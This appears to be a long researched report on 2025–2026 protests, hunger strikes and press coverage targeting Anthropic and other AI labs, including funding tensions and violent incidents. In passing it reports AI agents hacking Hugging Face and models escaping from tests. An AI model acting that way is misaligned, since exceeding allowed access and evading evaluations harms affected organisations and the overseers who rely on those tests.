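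Hendrycks thinks the money keeps safety groups quiet, while the newsletter and the student paper present it as funding alarm about AI. Kokotajlo spoke outside Anthropic's headquarters after his organisation had received grants from an early investor in the company, which counts against a strong version of Hendrycks's claim. But a director with staff to pay can't know in advance how much criticism a funder will tolerate, and may stay quiet as a result. Kokotajlo is also well known enough to replace a lost grant more easily than most.

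PauseAI had less money in reserve. A reader commenting on da Rui and Fournes's appeal for support noted that the group had money only until October, and asked what it had told its volunteers. Fournes nevertheless signed the statement in November as PauseAI's chief executive. The leaders of the group's largest funder, the Future of Life Institute, also signed, so his signature was unlikely to offend them.

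### Friends and former colleagues

Anthropic's own employees also have money to give away. One who joined in 2021 has described writing down in advance what would make them quit, such as a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy. They also resolved not to count their pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. This suggests the temptation could be strong, since an employee who has promised shares to charities can feel that leaving would hurt those charities too. Zeteo cites another employee, Drake Thomas, who promised to burn his equity to the ground for the sake of humanity's chances, and asks whether anyone would do so once the share sale had brought in billions.

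Some people outside Anthropic judge it partly by the people they know there. One critic of its Long-Term Benefit Trust argued that the Trust had little practical power over the company, but still considered Anthropic the best-governed company trying to build AGI. The critic credited Amodei and other executives, and said the opinion rested partly on connections and private knowledge. That knowledge may well be accurate, but outsiders can't check it, and people who run a company rarely tell their friends the worst about it.

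Effective altruists also complain that Anthropic's leaders have played down their connection to the movement. One argued that if people take money and staff from a community without admitting what they gained, others will have less reason to support that community. On this view, Anthropic owes the community something, and a protest outside its offices could feel like a dispute between members of the same community.

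In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, an interview on Shapira's programme Doom Debates, Elmore calls Joe Carlsmith a sellout for joining Anthropic. Carlsmith is a philosopher who has written about the risk that AI takes power from humans. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," Elmore says. She also criticises Yudkowsky, Mowshowitz and Shapira himself, who belongs to her organisation. Shapira credits her with raising uncomfortable truths but objects when she speculates about people's psychology, and asks whether her approach loses allies for little benefit.

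For a researcher with friends at Anthropic, supporting Elmore could therefore mean publicly taking sides against them. Elmore would presumably reply that those friendships are why the community was lenient with the company for so long. She may be right, but insulting people who have just joined Anthropic makes them less likely to tell her if they see something alarming there.

Employees may also face legal limits on what they can say. A summary of a post by Rob Wiblin on 80,000 Hours (2026) lists "fresh clauses gagging staff" among the recent actions of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but does not specify which of them introduced the clauses. In the post's title, Wiblin describes being "a pain in the ass" to AI companies, or inside them, as now a real job.

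### Disagreement about fasting

Everyone who signed the statement agrees that Anthropic is misleading people, but they would not necessarily sit in its doorway or go on hunger strike outside. When Reichstadter began his fast in September 2025, some of the harshest criticism came from readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum who shared his fear of AI. One reader called the fast closer to self-harm than to protest and suspected that it was secretly meant to "demonstrate fealty" to other radicals.

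Another critic, in a kinder tone, wanted people to "carefully do the math" before risking their lives. They proposed that the community assume most people who decide to sacrifice themselves have miscalculated, especially when others with the same values disagree. They also bet that experts on social movements would think little of these fasts.

Such a norm makes sense because someone who is frightened and alone can easily overestimate what a sacrifice will achieve, and friends may notice the mistake. But if would-be protesters always defer to the community, it will never learn anything about tactics it dislikes. The bet about experts was also uncertain. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Trazzi stopped on medical advice and told supporters that "the movement continues", which shows how the danger can be managed.

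Elliot Callender seems to take some risks on the calculation that he may not have long to live. In October 2026, a month before he began fasting outside Anthropic, he went to a picnic for people in San Francisco's AI scene, in a park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. He told the reporter for Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) that he now walks onto crossings before the cars have stopped. He accepts a one in 100 million chance of being hit to save 10 seconds, and said this would not be worth it if he had much more time left to live.

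His numbers are roughly consistent with his beliefs. If a person has *T* seconds left to live, a one in 100 million chance of death shortens their life by *T*/100,000,000 seconds on average. Saving 10 seconds outweighs that loss only if *T* is below a billion seconds, or about 32 years. An ordinary 22-year-old can expect to live much longer than that, so the gamble makes sense only for someone who expects AI to cut his life short.

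A long fast is far riskier. For someone with 30 years left to live, even a 1% chance of death would reduce life expectancy by almost four months. This estimate leaves out the grief of family and friends, the danger to anyone who copies the fast, and what the fast would achieve, which was the critics' main doubt. Callender partly addresses that doubt with his rule that he will stop if he finds a better use of his time, because it commits him to keep reconsidering whether the fast is worthwhile.

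At the picnic, Skye Gunasekaran, who researches how AI agents work together, said she agreed that safety was an engineering problem. "I pretty strongly disagree with that," Callender replied. Gunasekaran thought better cybersecurity would help a great deal, though she also favoured international cooperation to slow the race. Callender believed a superhuman system would only need to escape once. Someone who expects engineers to solve the problem has reason to keep them in their jobs at the labs, but Callender had decided to spend the rest of his life trying to stop AI from killing everyone.

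### Disagreement about breaking the law

PauseAI and PauseAI US stay within the law, unlike Stop AI, which makes it easier for them to approach officials. At a 2026 conference in Washington, PauseAI US arranged meetings with congressional offices for at least 60 people and trained volunteers to talk politely about a treaty. A volunteer with a recent arrest might find it harder to get those meetings. Stop AI tries to pressure the companies directly, so it depends less on good relations with congressional offices.

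Even signatories of the statement disagree with Stop AI about policy. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI told the volunteers in Washington that an official had asked whether they wanted China to win. He said he had answered that a unilateral pause would obviously be dumb. Stop AI thinks the United States should stop first, even if China carries on.

The attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026 gave cautious groups another reason to distance themselves from lawbreaking. The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online forum. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* found that people in the AI world quickly condemned the attack, while many outsiders joked about it or cheered. A group whose members have all promised to obey the law can more easily show that an attacker broke its rules. But it would be unfair to treat a non-violent sit-in as a step towards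 arson.

In December 2026, Pho described a gap between AI safety advocates' sense of urgency and their openness to drastic measures. Thousands of people work or campaign on AI safety, but police arrested only four at Anthropic in November, which supports his claim. Someone can, without hypocrisy, believe that extinction is likely and still think that blocking a lobby for two hours does nothing to prevent it. But many of the same people have jobs, friends and funding that an arrest could put at risk, and they can easily mistake worry about losing them for a judgement about tactics.

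Some are wary of involving the public at all. Katja Grace (2026), who studies the risks of AI, wrote in *Live disagreements with people around me* that some people seem to think of the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that one might awaken, with unpredictable results. Grace thinks involving the public is not very dangerous, and that it matters far more to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping too much of it. She compares fearing a permanent halt to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put it out, in case you never get warm again. The online reaction to the attack on Altman's home is some evidence for her colleagues' worry, although people who joke about violence online rarely commit it.

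80,000 Hours has moved closer to Grace's position. On 25 November, two days into Callender's fast, Wiblin argued that the public as a whole could probably have more effect than the AI companies, because politicians fear voters will blame them for a disaster. In 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, he listed seven ways to help without changing jobs, beginning with telling friends, family and colleagues about one's concerns. This approach asks much less of people than a sit-in does, and it puts pressure on governments instead of a company.

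A larger movement would also have to agree on what it wants. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* contrasts AI campaigners with the climate movement, whose very different groups all want to slow global heating. Striking screenwriters, residents fighting a data centre and researchers who fear superintelligence have no comparable shared goal. Some of them may have come closest to one in their disapproval of Anthropic, though that is not a policy.

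### People who came round to protest

Emma, a 28-year-old bartender in London, had never taken direct action before the autumn of 2026. She was alarmed that summer by the news that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and then by Coxon's resignation. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a reposted newspaper report, says she joined Pull The Plug, a group that disrupts industry events, and filmed two others unfurling a banner at a dinner where an Nvidia executive was speaking. She told the reporter that she wanted to show people "that they don't have to feel powerless". Her first target was a chipmaker, and she was not persuaded by an argument about which lab is worst.

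Pull The Plug began in January and has about 300 members. Its organisers say that an anonymous person who works in the AI industry gives it money, so industry money also pays for some of the movement's more disruptive protests. PauseAI attracted 681 volunteer sign-ups in the week of Coxon's warning. The comparison suggests that most newly alarmed people still choose a group that stays within the law, although filling in a form is much easier than interrupting a dinner.

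A MIRI employee who had worked on the institute's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warmed to PauseAI US more gradually. The employee went to the Washington conference in a personal capacity and attended their first protest, outside the Capitol. Arguments online had led them to expect to disagree with PauseAI US, but they found its treaty proposal very close to what they wanted to tell politicians themselves. They were uneasy when Elmore's talk called for "moralizing, confrontational advocacy", then noticed that nobody was encouraging volunteers to shout at people on social media. The protest attracted little attention from outsiders, but the employee still thought it worthwhile because it made participants feel part of a movement and more willing to attend another protest.

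A reader who cared just as much about extinction objected to the MIRI employee's account. PauseAI US had told volunteers that it cautiously supports some technical safety research, and the reader called such lukewarm support insane. The reader thought that only an international agreement could stop AGI, so individual researchers who left the field would merely slow it down, and that people should meanwhile put everything they could into alignment. The employee supported many kinds of alignment research but thought that some work sold as safety mainly makes models more capable. PauseAI US also refuses to work with the labs because it believes companies too easily capture the people who advise them.

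## How has the press told the story?

There is no known count or systematic study of press reports on the protests at Anthropic, so the most common way of telling the story is unknown. But many outlets covered the same few events and described them quite differently.

Local reporters mostly treated the protests as news about the city and its people. In September 2025, The San Francisco Standard interviewed Guido Reichstadter on Howard Street and listed each of his demands. Just before the share sale in November 2026, KALW gave the sale's likely effect on the local economy at least as much space as Stop AI's singing. Africanews, writing for readers far from San Francisco, mentioned that the September marchers had passed a self-driving Waymo. It also connected the march to OpenAI's disclosure of six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models.

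Technology sites often rewrote other outlets' interviews in a livelier tone. Thubron's *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices* began with "WTF?!" Gadget Review's *Protesters Target Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Literally Starving Themselves to Stop AI* asked readers to imagine being "so terrified of artificial intelligence" that they would starve themselves outside a company's office. The site says AI helps shape its articles.

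Headlines about the same fast also differed in emphasis. SFGATE ran "At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week", which contrasted the company's wealth with the man's hunger and didn't mention AI. Business Insider began its headline with "The threat of 'superhuman' AI", putting the danger before the protester.

### An odd man or a serious warning?

A person fasting alone on a pavement is easy to present as an eccentric. UnHerd's long profile of Reichstadter was sympathetic, but it described him as alone in the shadow of the building and "almost frail". Tom's Hardware was drier in 2026, writing of "a fellow by the name of Elliot Callender" who seemed "gung-ho" about his chances.

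Other reporters made the fear seem more credible by quoting famous people who shared it. Business Insider cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who thought many people in big companies were publicly playing down the risk. Zhou quoted Elon Musk on the possibility of "civilizational destruction", but also cited the scientist Gary Marcus, who said a future AI might outwit people but current systems could not. Business Insider also quoted Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. This prediction made Reichstadter's alarm look less unusual, although he was fasting about a very different danger from job loss.

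By November 2026 the protesters had experts of their own. Katsuyama presented her report on the rally, held on the day of the share sale, under the words "sounding the alarm", and told viewers that Daniel Kokotajlo had left a high salary at OpenAI and testified before Congress. Tom's Hardware wrote about Callender only days later, so the difference in tone probably came as much from the kind of protest and outlet as from any change in how seriously the press took the danger.

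### Sympathy without agreement

Futurism, a technology news site, was more sympathetic to Reichstadter than to his argument. On the third day of the fast, Wilkins portrayed him as unswayed by the industry's appeal and quoted his statement that the race must stop. Wilkins began the next sentence with "Indeed", as if to back him up, but then reported that AGI was probably decades away, if it ever came. He cited unnamed scholars who called talk of a race to AGI "a calculated campaign" by technology giants to keep investors interested, frighten regulators and win defence contracts.

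If those scholars were right, Reichstadter was starving himself over a danger that the companies had largely invented, and was helping to advertise their products. Wilkins didn't draw that conclusion. He turned to Kim Crawley, the founder of a separate group called StopGenAI, who complained that technology billionaires want to "eliminate paying humans for our thinking labor". Her complaint doesn't depend on superintelligence, so a reader who doubted Reichstadter's premise could still side with him.

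After the march in March 2026, Futurism similarly argued that whether Claude would start killing everyone "may be beside the point", because the US military was already using it to pick targets. The marchers were unlikely to agree that extinction was beside the point.

The claim that AGI was decades away looks weaker than it did in September 2025. A year later, a Bloomberg Opinion column republished by Mint noted that leaders of OpenAI and Nvidia were saying their software had become smarter than humans. These leaders have products to sell, which worries people who see the whole subject as hype, but a company can also profit from a true warning. Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise—and it's starting to turn violent*, called fear "pretty effective marketing" but allowed that it might be justified in the case of Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public as too dangerous.

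The marketing theory also doesn't easily explain why people would give something up to issue the warning. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* reported that Jacob Coxon wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" when he left Anthropic. His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the danger.

### A company that warns and sells

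Reporters who doubted the danger could still accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy, since the charge requires only a mismatch between the company's words and its conduct. In *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, Wilkins wrote of Amodei's "adult-in-the-room schtick". He contrasted Amodei's description of AGI as a "marketing term" with a prediction by Anthropic co-founder Benjamin Mann that it could arrive as early as 2027 or 2028.

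The column in Mint made the same charge at greater length. The columnist asked why an intelligence explosion would be safer if it started at Anthropic, and complained that Amodei had never explained how racing harder would ease everyone's worries. Reichstadter had asked Amodei much the same thing in his letter. But the columnist thought cybersecurity and privacy were more sensible worries than extinction, and quoted the computer scientist Andrew Ng's comparison of fears of extinction to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The column appeared in the month of the protesters' third march but did not mention them.

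This kind of coverage helps the activists embarrass Anthropic more than it helps them argue for a pause. Someone who reads that Anthropic is a hypocrite may conclude either that it should stop building dangerous AI or that it should stop exaggerating the danger.

### What did readers learn about the demands?

The full articles usually explained the demands better than the headlines did. The San Francisco Standard described the hunger strikers in its headline as "calling for an end to AI", which neither Reichstadter nor Michaël Trazzi wanted. Its article accurately reported Reichstadter's demands, including that Anthropic use its resources to halt the race through international negotiations. But it also said that Trazzi, "like Reichstadter", wanted a halt if other companies paused too, though Reichstadter had set no such condition.

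Reporters left out Trazzi's condition, that the other labs pause too, more often than any other detail. Business Insider quoted it in full, but its photo caption and summary said only that he was demanding a halt to AI development. Futurism reported that the marchers in March 2026 wanted "a complete stop to AI development", then that they wanted Amodei to commit to pausing, and didn't mention the condition in either place. Without it, readers couldn't see how the marchers had answered the worry about less careful rivals.

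Recursive self-improvement is harder to explain, but Katsuyama did it well by quoting Kokotajlo's description of a swarm of AIs that write code, run experiments and train new AIs. She reported that protesters wanted more government regulation, which is milder than the ban the organisers had asked for. Tom's Hardware described recursive self-improvement as a training method in which a model improves itself through repeated tests, which makes it sound like routine engineering. But it was one of the few short reports to give both the main argument against stopping and Callender's reply.

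### How the errors spread

Even simple facts about Reichstadter's fast vary between reports. His own board counted from 1 September 2025.

| Report | His age | Day count | First day this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Insider | 45 | A week on Sunday 7 September | 1 September |
| SFGATE | – | Eighth day on Tuesday 9 September | 2 September |
| Zhou | 45 | Ninth day, with a photograph from 10 September | 2 September |
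| The San Francisco Standard | 45 | Set up on 1 September | 1 September |

The largest error is in Eulerpool's *Dramatic Hunger Strike Against Uncontrolled AI Development* (2025), an article on a financial data site, which gives Reichstadter's age as 56. Reporters who had spoken to him gave it as 45, as did Goldman the following April. Eulerpool mentions The San Francisco Standard's coverage, so its writer could have found the right age there. The article also credits Reichstadter with organising demonstrations at Google DeepMind, but Trazzi started the fast there.

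Eulerpool put the fast at 24 days in an article dated 26 September, which was day 26. The writer probably took the count from an earlier report and didn't update it. Reichstadter may have caused some of the confusion himself, because Thubron reproduced a post dated 7 September in which Reichstadter called it day five. He may have posted an older video.

Careless reporting can also affect facts that matter more than a date. Eulerpool reports that Denys Sheremet ended his fast in London after 16 days. That fits his plan to stay for one to three weeks, but the article has so many other mistakes that it is a poor source for the claim.

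Reporters who rewrite other outlets' stories can also present claims as facts. Business Insider made clear that it had only Reichstadter's word that his letter reached Amodei's desk, but Thubron reported this as fact. Thubron also copied Business Insider's description of Reichstadter as the founder of Stop AI, although he may already have left the group. KQED still called him a member in December. Whether he belonged to the group mattered more after November 2025, when reports about violence began to mention Stop AI.

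### Sam Kirchner and the lockdown at OpenAI

In autumn 2025, Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko. UnHerd reported that he wanted the group to talk about more than extinction, because people who get too scared "just kind of shut down". Sam Kirchner, the group's 27-year-old co-founder, apparently saw this as a retreat from the group's radical message. He stormed out of a planning meeting in November, then returned to ask for access to the group's money. When he didn't get it, he allegedly hit Yakko several times in the head. Yakko says Kirchner told him "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner later apologised, but Stop AI expelled him and he disappeared.

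On Friday 21 November, OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside. *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist* (Jacobine, 2025) reproduced the opening of Wired's report, which quoted an internal message about a man from Stop AI who had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". According to Goldman, callers told the police that Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". UnHerd gave a milder account, reporting that a member of Stop AI called the police as a precaution and that members knew of no specific threat. Kirchner's intentions remain unclear.

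Wired wrote cautiously of an "alleged threat" from someone "previously associated" with Stop AI. Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* later called him "an anti-AI diehard". Gizchina's *Anti-AI extremists' violent threats force OpenAI to lock San Francisco office* (2025) appeared nine days after the lockdown. Its headline referred to several extremists, although the alleged threat came from one man, and its text described his reported interest in harming people as a plan.

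Journalists and commentators also disagreed about what the affair meant. According to Briefly's digest, *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*, SFGATE told it partly as the story of a missing man and the friends looking for him. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* treated it as a case of radicalisation, in which abstract fears had become threats against real people. Some activists partly agreed, including Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, who asked people to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027.

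Stop AI said it was committed to nonviolence, and PauseAI said it had no affiliation with Kirchner. At the end of the year Stop AI held a vigil at City Hall and prayed for every human life, including those of people who work at AI companies. Its organiser Wynd Kaufmyn told UnHerd that the group didn't want its message "to be all doom". Yakko had begun this change in tone before Kirchner disappeared, so bad publicity can't have been the only reason.

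### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's house in San Francisco. About an hour later police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. Nolan reports that he had a manifesto warning of humanity's extinction. Two days later police arrested two more people after someone fired a gun near Altman's property, though it was unclear whether Altman was the target.

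Goldman's article about the attack was headlined "Meet the anti-AI groups facing questions". Nobody had accused PauseAI or Stop AI of taking part. They were linked to it because Moreno-Gama had used their online forums. In December 2025 he wrote in PauseAI's forum that "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", but PauseAI said none of his messages explicitly called for violence. Stop AI said he had asked in its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would.

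Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, who was on her way to a peaceful demonstration in Washington when the attack happened, said the press had "really smeared" her group by connecting it to the attack. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of such groups, thought they bore some responsibility. She accepted that Elmore had never advocated violence, but argued that constant talk of extinction can radicalise young and anxious followers. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thought that ignoring their concerns could feed extremism. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said her group's protests "give people something other than violence to do".

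One suspect's case can't show which of them is right, because Moreno-Gama may have learned his fear from activists, from the companies' own warnings, or from neither. Nolan pointed out that hostility to AI was widespread anyway, citing an NBC News poll in which 46% of voters viewed AI negatively and 26% positively.

Kirchner's alleged threats and the attack on Altman's home concerned OpenAI, not Anthropic. But Goldman's article about the firebombing also mentioned Reichstadter's peaceful hunger strike outside Anthropic, so some readers would have first heard of the strike there. Some reports of later protests at Anthropic did not mention Kirchner or the attack, including Africanews's coverage of the September march and Katsuyama's of the four arrests in November.

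Some of the violent talk blamed on activists may not have come from them. In September 2026 Obsolete reported that the journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, of the watchdog group the Midas Project, had connected an X account called "John Doomer" to Build American AI. Build American AI is the sister organisation of Leading the Future, a political committee funded by the AI industry. Two weeks before the attack on Altman's home, the account posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". There is no known evidence that Moreno-Gama saw the post.

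## Have the protests changed anything?

There is no clear record of anyone at Anthropic, or any activist, saying that a protest changed one of the company's decisions. The protests' clearest effect has been on the movement itself, where Guido Reichstadter's fast led other people to protest. The protests may also have influenced employees or the public, but many other events in 2026 could have influenced them more.

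### Company policy

Comparing dates rules out some claims of influence and weakens others.

| Protest | What Anthropic did next | Gap | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichstadter's fast, September 2025 | Dropped its promise to pause (February 2026) | Five months | Political and competitive changes, by the company's account |
| March of 21 March 2026 | Said that slowing development would likely be good (June) | Over two months | Claude's growing part in research; plans for a share sale |
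| March of 11 July | Paused some evaluations; Dario Amodei called for a slower pace (by mid-September) | About two months | Break-ins by AI models; the employees' letter; Jacob Coxon's resignation |
| March of 17 September | Warned investors of existential risk (October) | Weeks | The duty to disclose serious risks before a share sale |

After the fast, Anthropic's policy moved away from what Reichstadter wanted. Amodei called for a slower pace the week before the September march, so the march can't have prompted his call. The July march was early enough to have contributed, but the summer's break-ins explain Anthropic's response better. The company paused tests and added monitoring, as one would expect after models had escaped from tests. It did not promise the conditional pause the marchers had asked for.

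Amodei's essay was closer to the marchers' demand, but it came only a few days after Coxon's resignation. In a thread reproduced in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, Coxon wrote that "warning shots" like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had made agreements between American labs to pace themselves more viable.

Government pressure is a weaker explanation, since politicians pushed in opposite directions. Senator Bernie Sanders called on the big technology companies to pause, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'*. Formosa Deportiva reported that President Trump wanted AI companies to "self-police", even though some of them had asked for federal rules.

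The fasts came closest to success at Google DeepMind. Michaël Trazzi fasted there in September 2025 to call for a conditional pause, and four months later a Bloomberg journalist publicly asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, almost exactly the question Trazzi had been asking. Trazzi's campaign may have prompted the question, but there is no clear evidence that it did, and Hassabis's answer fell short of a promise.

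Anthropic's failure to credit the protesters is weak evidence that they had no effect, because a company that admits to giving in to protests can expect more of them. Former employees have less reason to keep quiet, so their testimony would be more useful.

### Employees

Coxon did not cite the protests as a reason for leaving, and he joined one only after resigning. According to an interview quoted by Common Dreams, he had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

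Most of the other evidence is activists' reports that employees were sympathetic, but employees can sympathise with a hunger striker without changing what they do at work.

Employees can sometimes change a technology company's plans. Google declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after its staff objected. The episode was prominent enough that *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, asked respondents whether they supported Google's decision. But Google could give up one contract without giving up its main business, whereas Anthropic has told investors that its future depends on AI speeding up AI research. Protesters outside 500 Howard Street would first have to persuade Anthropic's staff to take up their cause, and the staff would then have to win a much larger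 concession.

### Public opinion

Before the fasts, Americans were fairly favorable towards AI. In a 2018 survey, 41% supported its development, 28% were neutral and 10% didn't know. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a project that repeated the same question every week on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Over 82 weeks, average support never fell below the midpoint of 4. By the spring of 2026, far more voters viewed AI negatively than positively in the NBC News poll. The questions differ, so the polls don't show how much opinion changed, but it has probably worsened.

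Many people who liked AI still wanted caution. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found that the American public already supported slowing advanced AI development in 2023. Transformer reported that the share of people in Britain who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% in 2023 to 72% in the Ada Lovelace Institute's next survey. The institute published that survey before Reichstadter began his fast, so his fast can't have caused the rise.

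Other campaigners reached far more people than the protesters at Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described how some people in AI safety were trying to persuade a mass audience that superintelligence could end civilisation. One of them, Jeffrey Ladish of the non-profit Palisade Research, appeared in a viral video with Sanders and in the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the danger. The trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April. Job losses, data centres and the summer's hacking probably changed some minds too.

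Disruption can also attract attention. In September 2026 a member of Pull The Plug climbed onto a chair at a London AI conference and gave a speech that got 153,000 likes on Instagram, according to Formosa Deportiva. Srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* retold the group's interruption of a London dinner for young readers in Croatia. But many people who liked the speech may already have agreed with it.

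No known survey or experiment from 2025 or 2026 measures whether AI protests changed anyone's mind. A weekly poll like the one above could help, and its designer wanted comparable figures from before, during and after major incidents. But one man's fast would have to shift national opinion a good deal to stand out from ordinary weekly variation.

### Recruitment

There is better evidence that the protests inspired further protests. UnHerd reports that Reichstadter inspired Trazzi's fast, and Trazzi went on to organise the three marches of 2026. Activists in India also went on hunger strike over superintelligence in 2025, according to Transformer. Reichstadter therefore had some part in bringing hundreds of people to protest at Anthropic within a year. His part may not have been decisive, since Trazzi also cited Gandhi's fasts as an inspiration, and a short, sparsely attended PauseAI protest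 had already left him wanting to do something harder to ignore.

Alarming news has recruited people much faster. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the attack on Hugging Face, then reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, almost 14 times the original rate. PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, which may account for some of the increase. The supporter list of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old countryside charity, grew from 400 to 4,000 as developers planned data centres nearby, which gave people specific buildings to oppose.

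The London protests are some evidence that organising works without a disaster. About 60 people attended a PauseAI protest at Google DeepMind in the summer of 2025, and around 300 marched past AI companies' offices the following February, months before the attack on Hugging Face. About half of the 300 came through Pull The Plug, a new group whose members cared more about AI's existing harms, so the growth came largely from an alliance. When PauseAI's British branch marched again in November, Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* put the crowd at "hundreds", so a summer of frightening news had apparently not made it many times larger.

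Few people have gone as far as Reichstadter. Transformer reported that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US once said people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". They are presumably even less willing to go on hunger strike.

### When do hunger strikes work?

The broadest study, *Starving for change* (Scanlan, Cooper Stoll and Lumm, 2008), examined hunger strikes from 1906 to 2004 using reports in The New York Times, The Economist and Keesing's, a news archive. It found that the strikes were typically small, brief and "relatively successful tactics against the state". People tended to use them when they had little power and few political openings, and much depended on whether outsiders took up the cause.

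This finding probably makes the tactic look better than it is, because newspapers are more likely to report a strike that draws a crowd or wins something than one that ends quietly after two days. *Characteristics of Inmates Who Initiate Hunger Strikes* (Reeves, Tamburello and colleagues, 2017) used medical records from an American state prison system instead and counted 292 strikes between January 2005 and September 2015. Of these, 71% lasted three days or less, and presumably very few made the news. Reichstadter's 30-day strike was far longer than most of these, so a lack of persistence doesn't explain why he failed.

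In his University of Bergen master's thesis, *Achieving justice by starvation*, Hagesæter tried to predict how hunger strikes end. He sorted media-reported cases into four outcomes: the target made concessions, the strikers gave up, someone died, or the authorities ended the strike by force. He then used a multinomial logit model to estimate how each circumstance changed the odds of one outcome relative to another. Coalition governments were more willing to make concessions, and strikers had slightly better chances outside democracies. States also learned from earlier strikes how to avoid deaths.

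Anthropic may also have learned that it can ignore a hunger strike. In 2025 it ignored a hunger striker for 30 days, and he went home with no obvious harm to the company. Elliot Callender began his fast after that.

Most of the research is about governments, and a hunger strike pressures a government differently from a company. Beautiful Trouble's *Hunger strike*, a guide for activists, describes authorities who must either let a prisoner die or release them. The prison controls the striker's food, medical care and freedom, so the public will hold it responsible for a death. It can force-feed the striker, but that looks cruel too. Anthropic had no such control over Reichstadter, who could eat whenever he chose. If he had died, many people would have blamed him, or nobody.

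One way to put this is that a target will give in when refusing would be worse for it than conceding. Conceding means meeting the demand and risking further strikes. Reichstadter's demand was easy to meet, since the meeting he requested would have taken perhaps an hour of Amodei's time. But if Anthropic worried that agreeing would bring another striker the next week, and expected little bad publicity from refusing, it still had reason to say no.

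Hunger strikes outside prison can succeed. Grasso's *Starving for Justice* describes how New York taxi drivers fasted outside City Hall in 2021 for relief from crushing debts. That November the city and the largest lender agreed to restructure the loans. The drivers had a specific demand, a union behind them and elected officials who could help pay for the debt relief. Anthropic's leaders don't face voters, but they do need to keep customers and employees.

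| Fast | Could the target grant the demand? | Who bore the cost of refusal? | Who fasted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish republican prisoners, 1981 | Yes | The prisoners, ten of whom died, and the government holding them | A series of prisoners | No concessions before it ended |
| New York taxi drivers, 2021 | Yes, with the lender's help | The drivers, and politicians who needed votes | Drivers and supporters | Debt relief |
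| Reichstadter, 2025 | A meeting, yes; an end to the global race, no | Almost entirely Reichstadter | One person | No known reply |
| Callender, 2026 | A product warning, yes; a treaty, no | Mostly Callender | One person, joined by another for a planned four days | No known reply by 2 December |

Competition makes the larger demands even harder to meet. The British government could recognise prisoners' political status without losing business to another government, whereas Anthropic would lose customers if it stopped research alone. Callender's proposed warning mostly avoids this problem, but it still carries some commercial risk because Anthropic would be the only lab telling its customers that its products might kill everyone. InternetUA reports that he wants the warning to reach about 250 million users, which is a far larger audience than his fast has had.

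A fast can help a movement even if it fails to win its demand. After hunger strikers died in 1981, IRA recruitment increased and the international press became much more supportive, according to Waging Nonviolence's *Rules for (hunger-striking) radicals* (2013). The British government also relaxed some prison rules within days of the strike's end. The American suffragist Alice Paul went on hunger strike in prison in 1917 and, after her release, campaigned for the constitutional amendment that gave women the vote, according to USC Dornsife's *Inmates’ hunger strikes take powerful stands against injustice*. Both cases involved an organised movement with many supporters. *Dynamics of Prison*, an article on Palestinian prisoners, argues that hunger strikes don't work when they are separate from a larger strategy. Reichstadter had very little organisation behind him in September 2025. Callender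 has somewhat more, since Ban RSI rallied outside the same building four days before he began and he has given supporters a request to make of the governor.

### Marches and blockades

Research on ordinary protests is stronger, partly because researchers can use the weather. Rain keeps people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics. If a national protest draws fewer people in rainy places, and those places later vote differently from similar dry ones, the protest probably caused the difference. Michael Dickens (2025), in *Do Protests Work?*, reviewed five studies of this general type, most of them based on rainfall. He set one aside because it failed a check for false effects. He was 90% confident that protests work in certain contexts, but unsure how far the results generalise.

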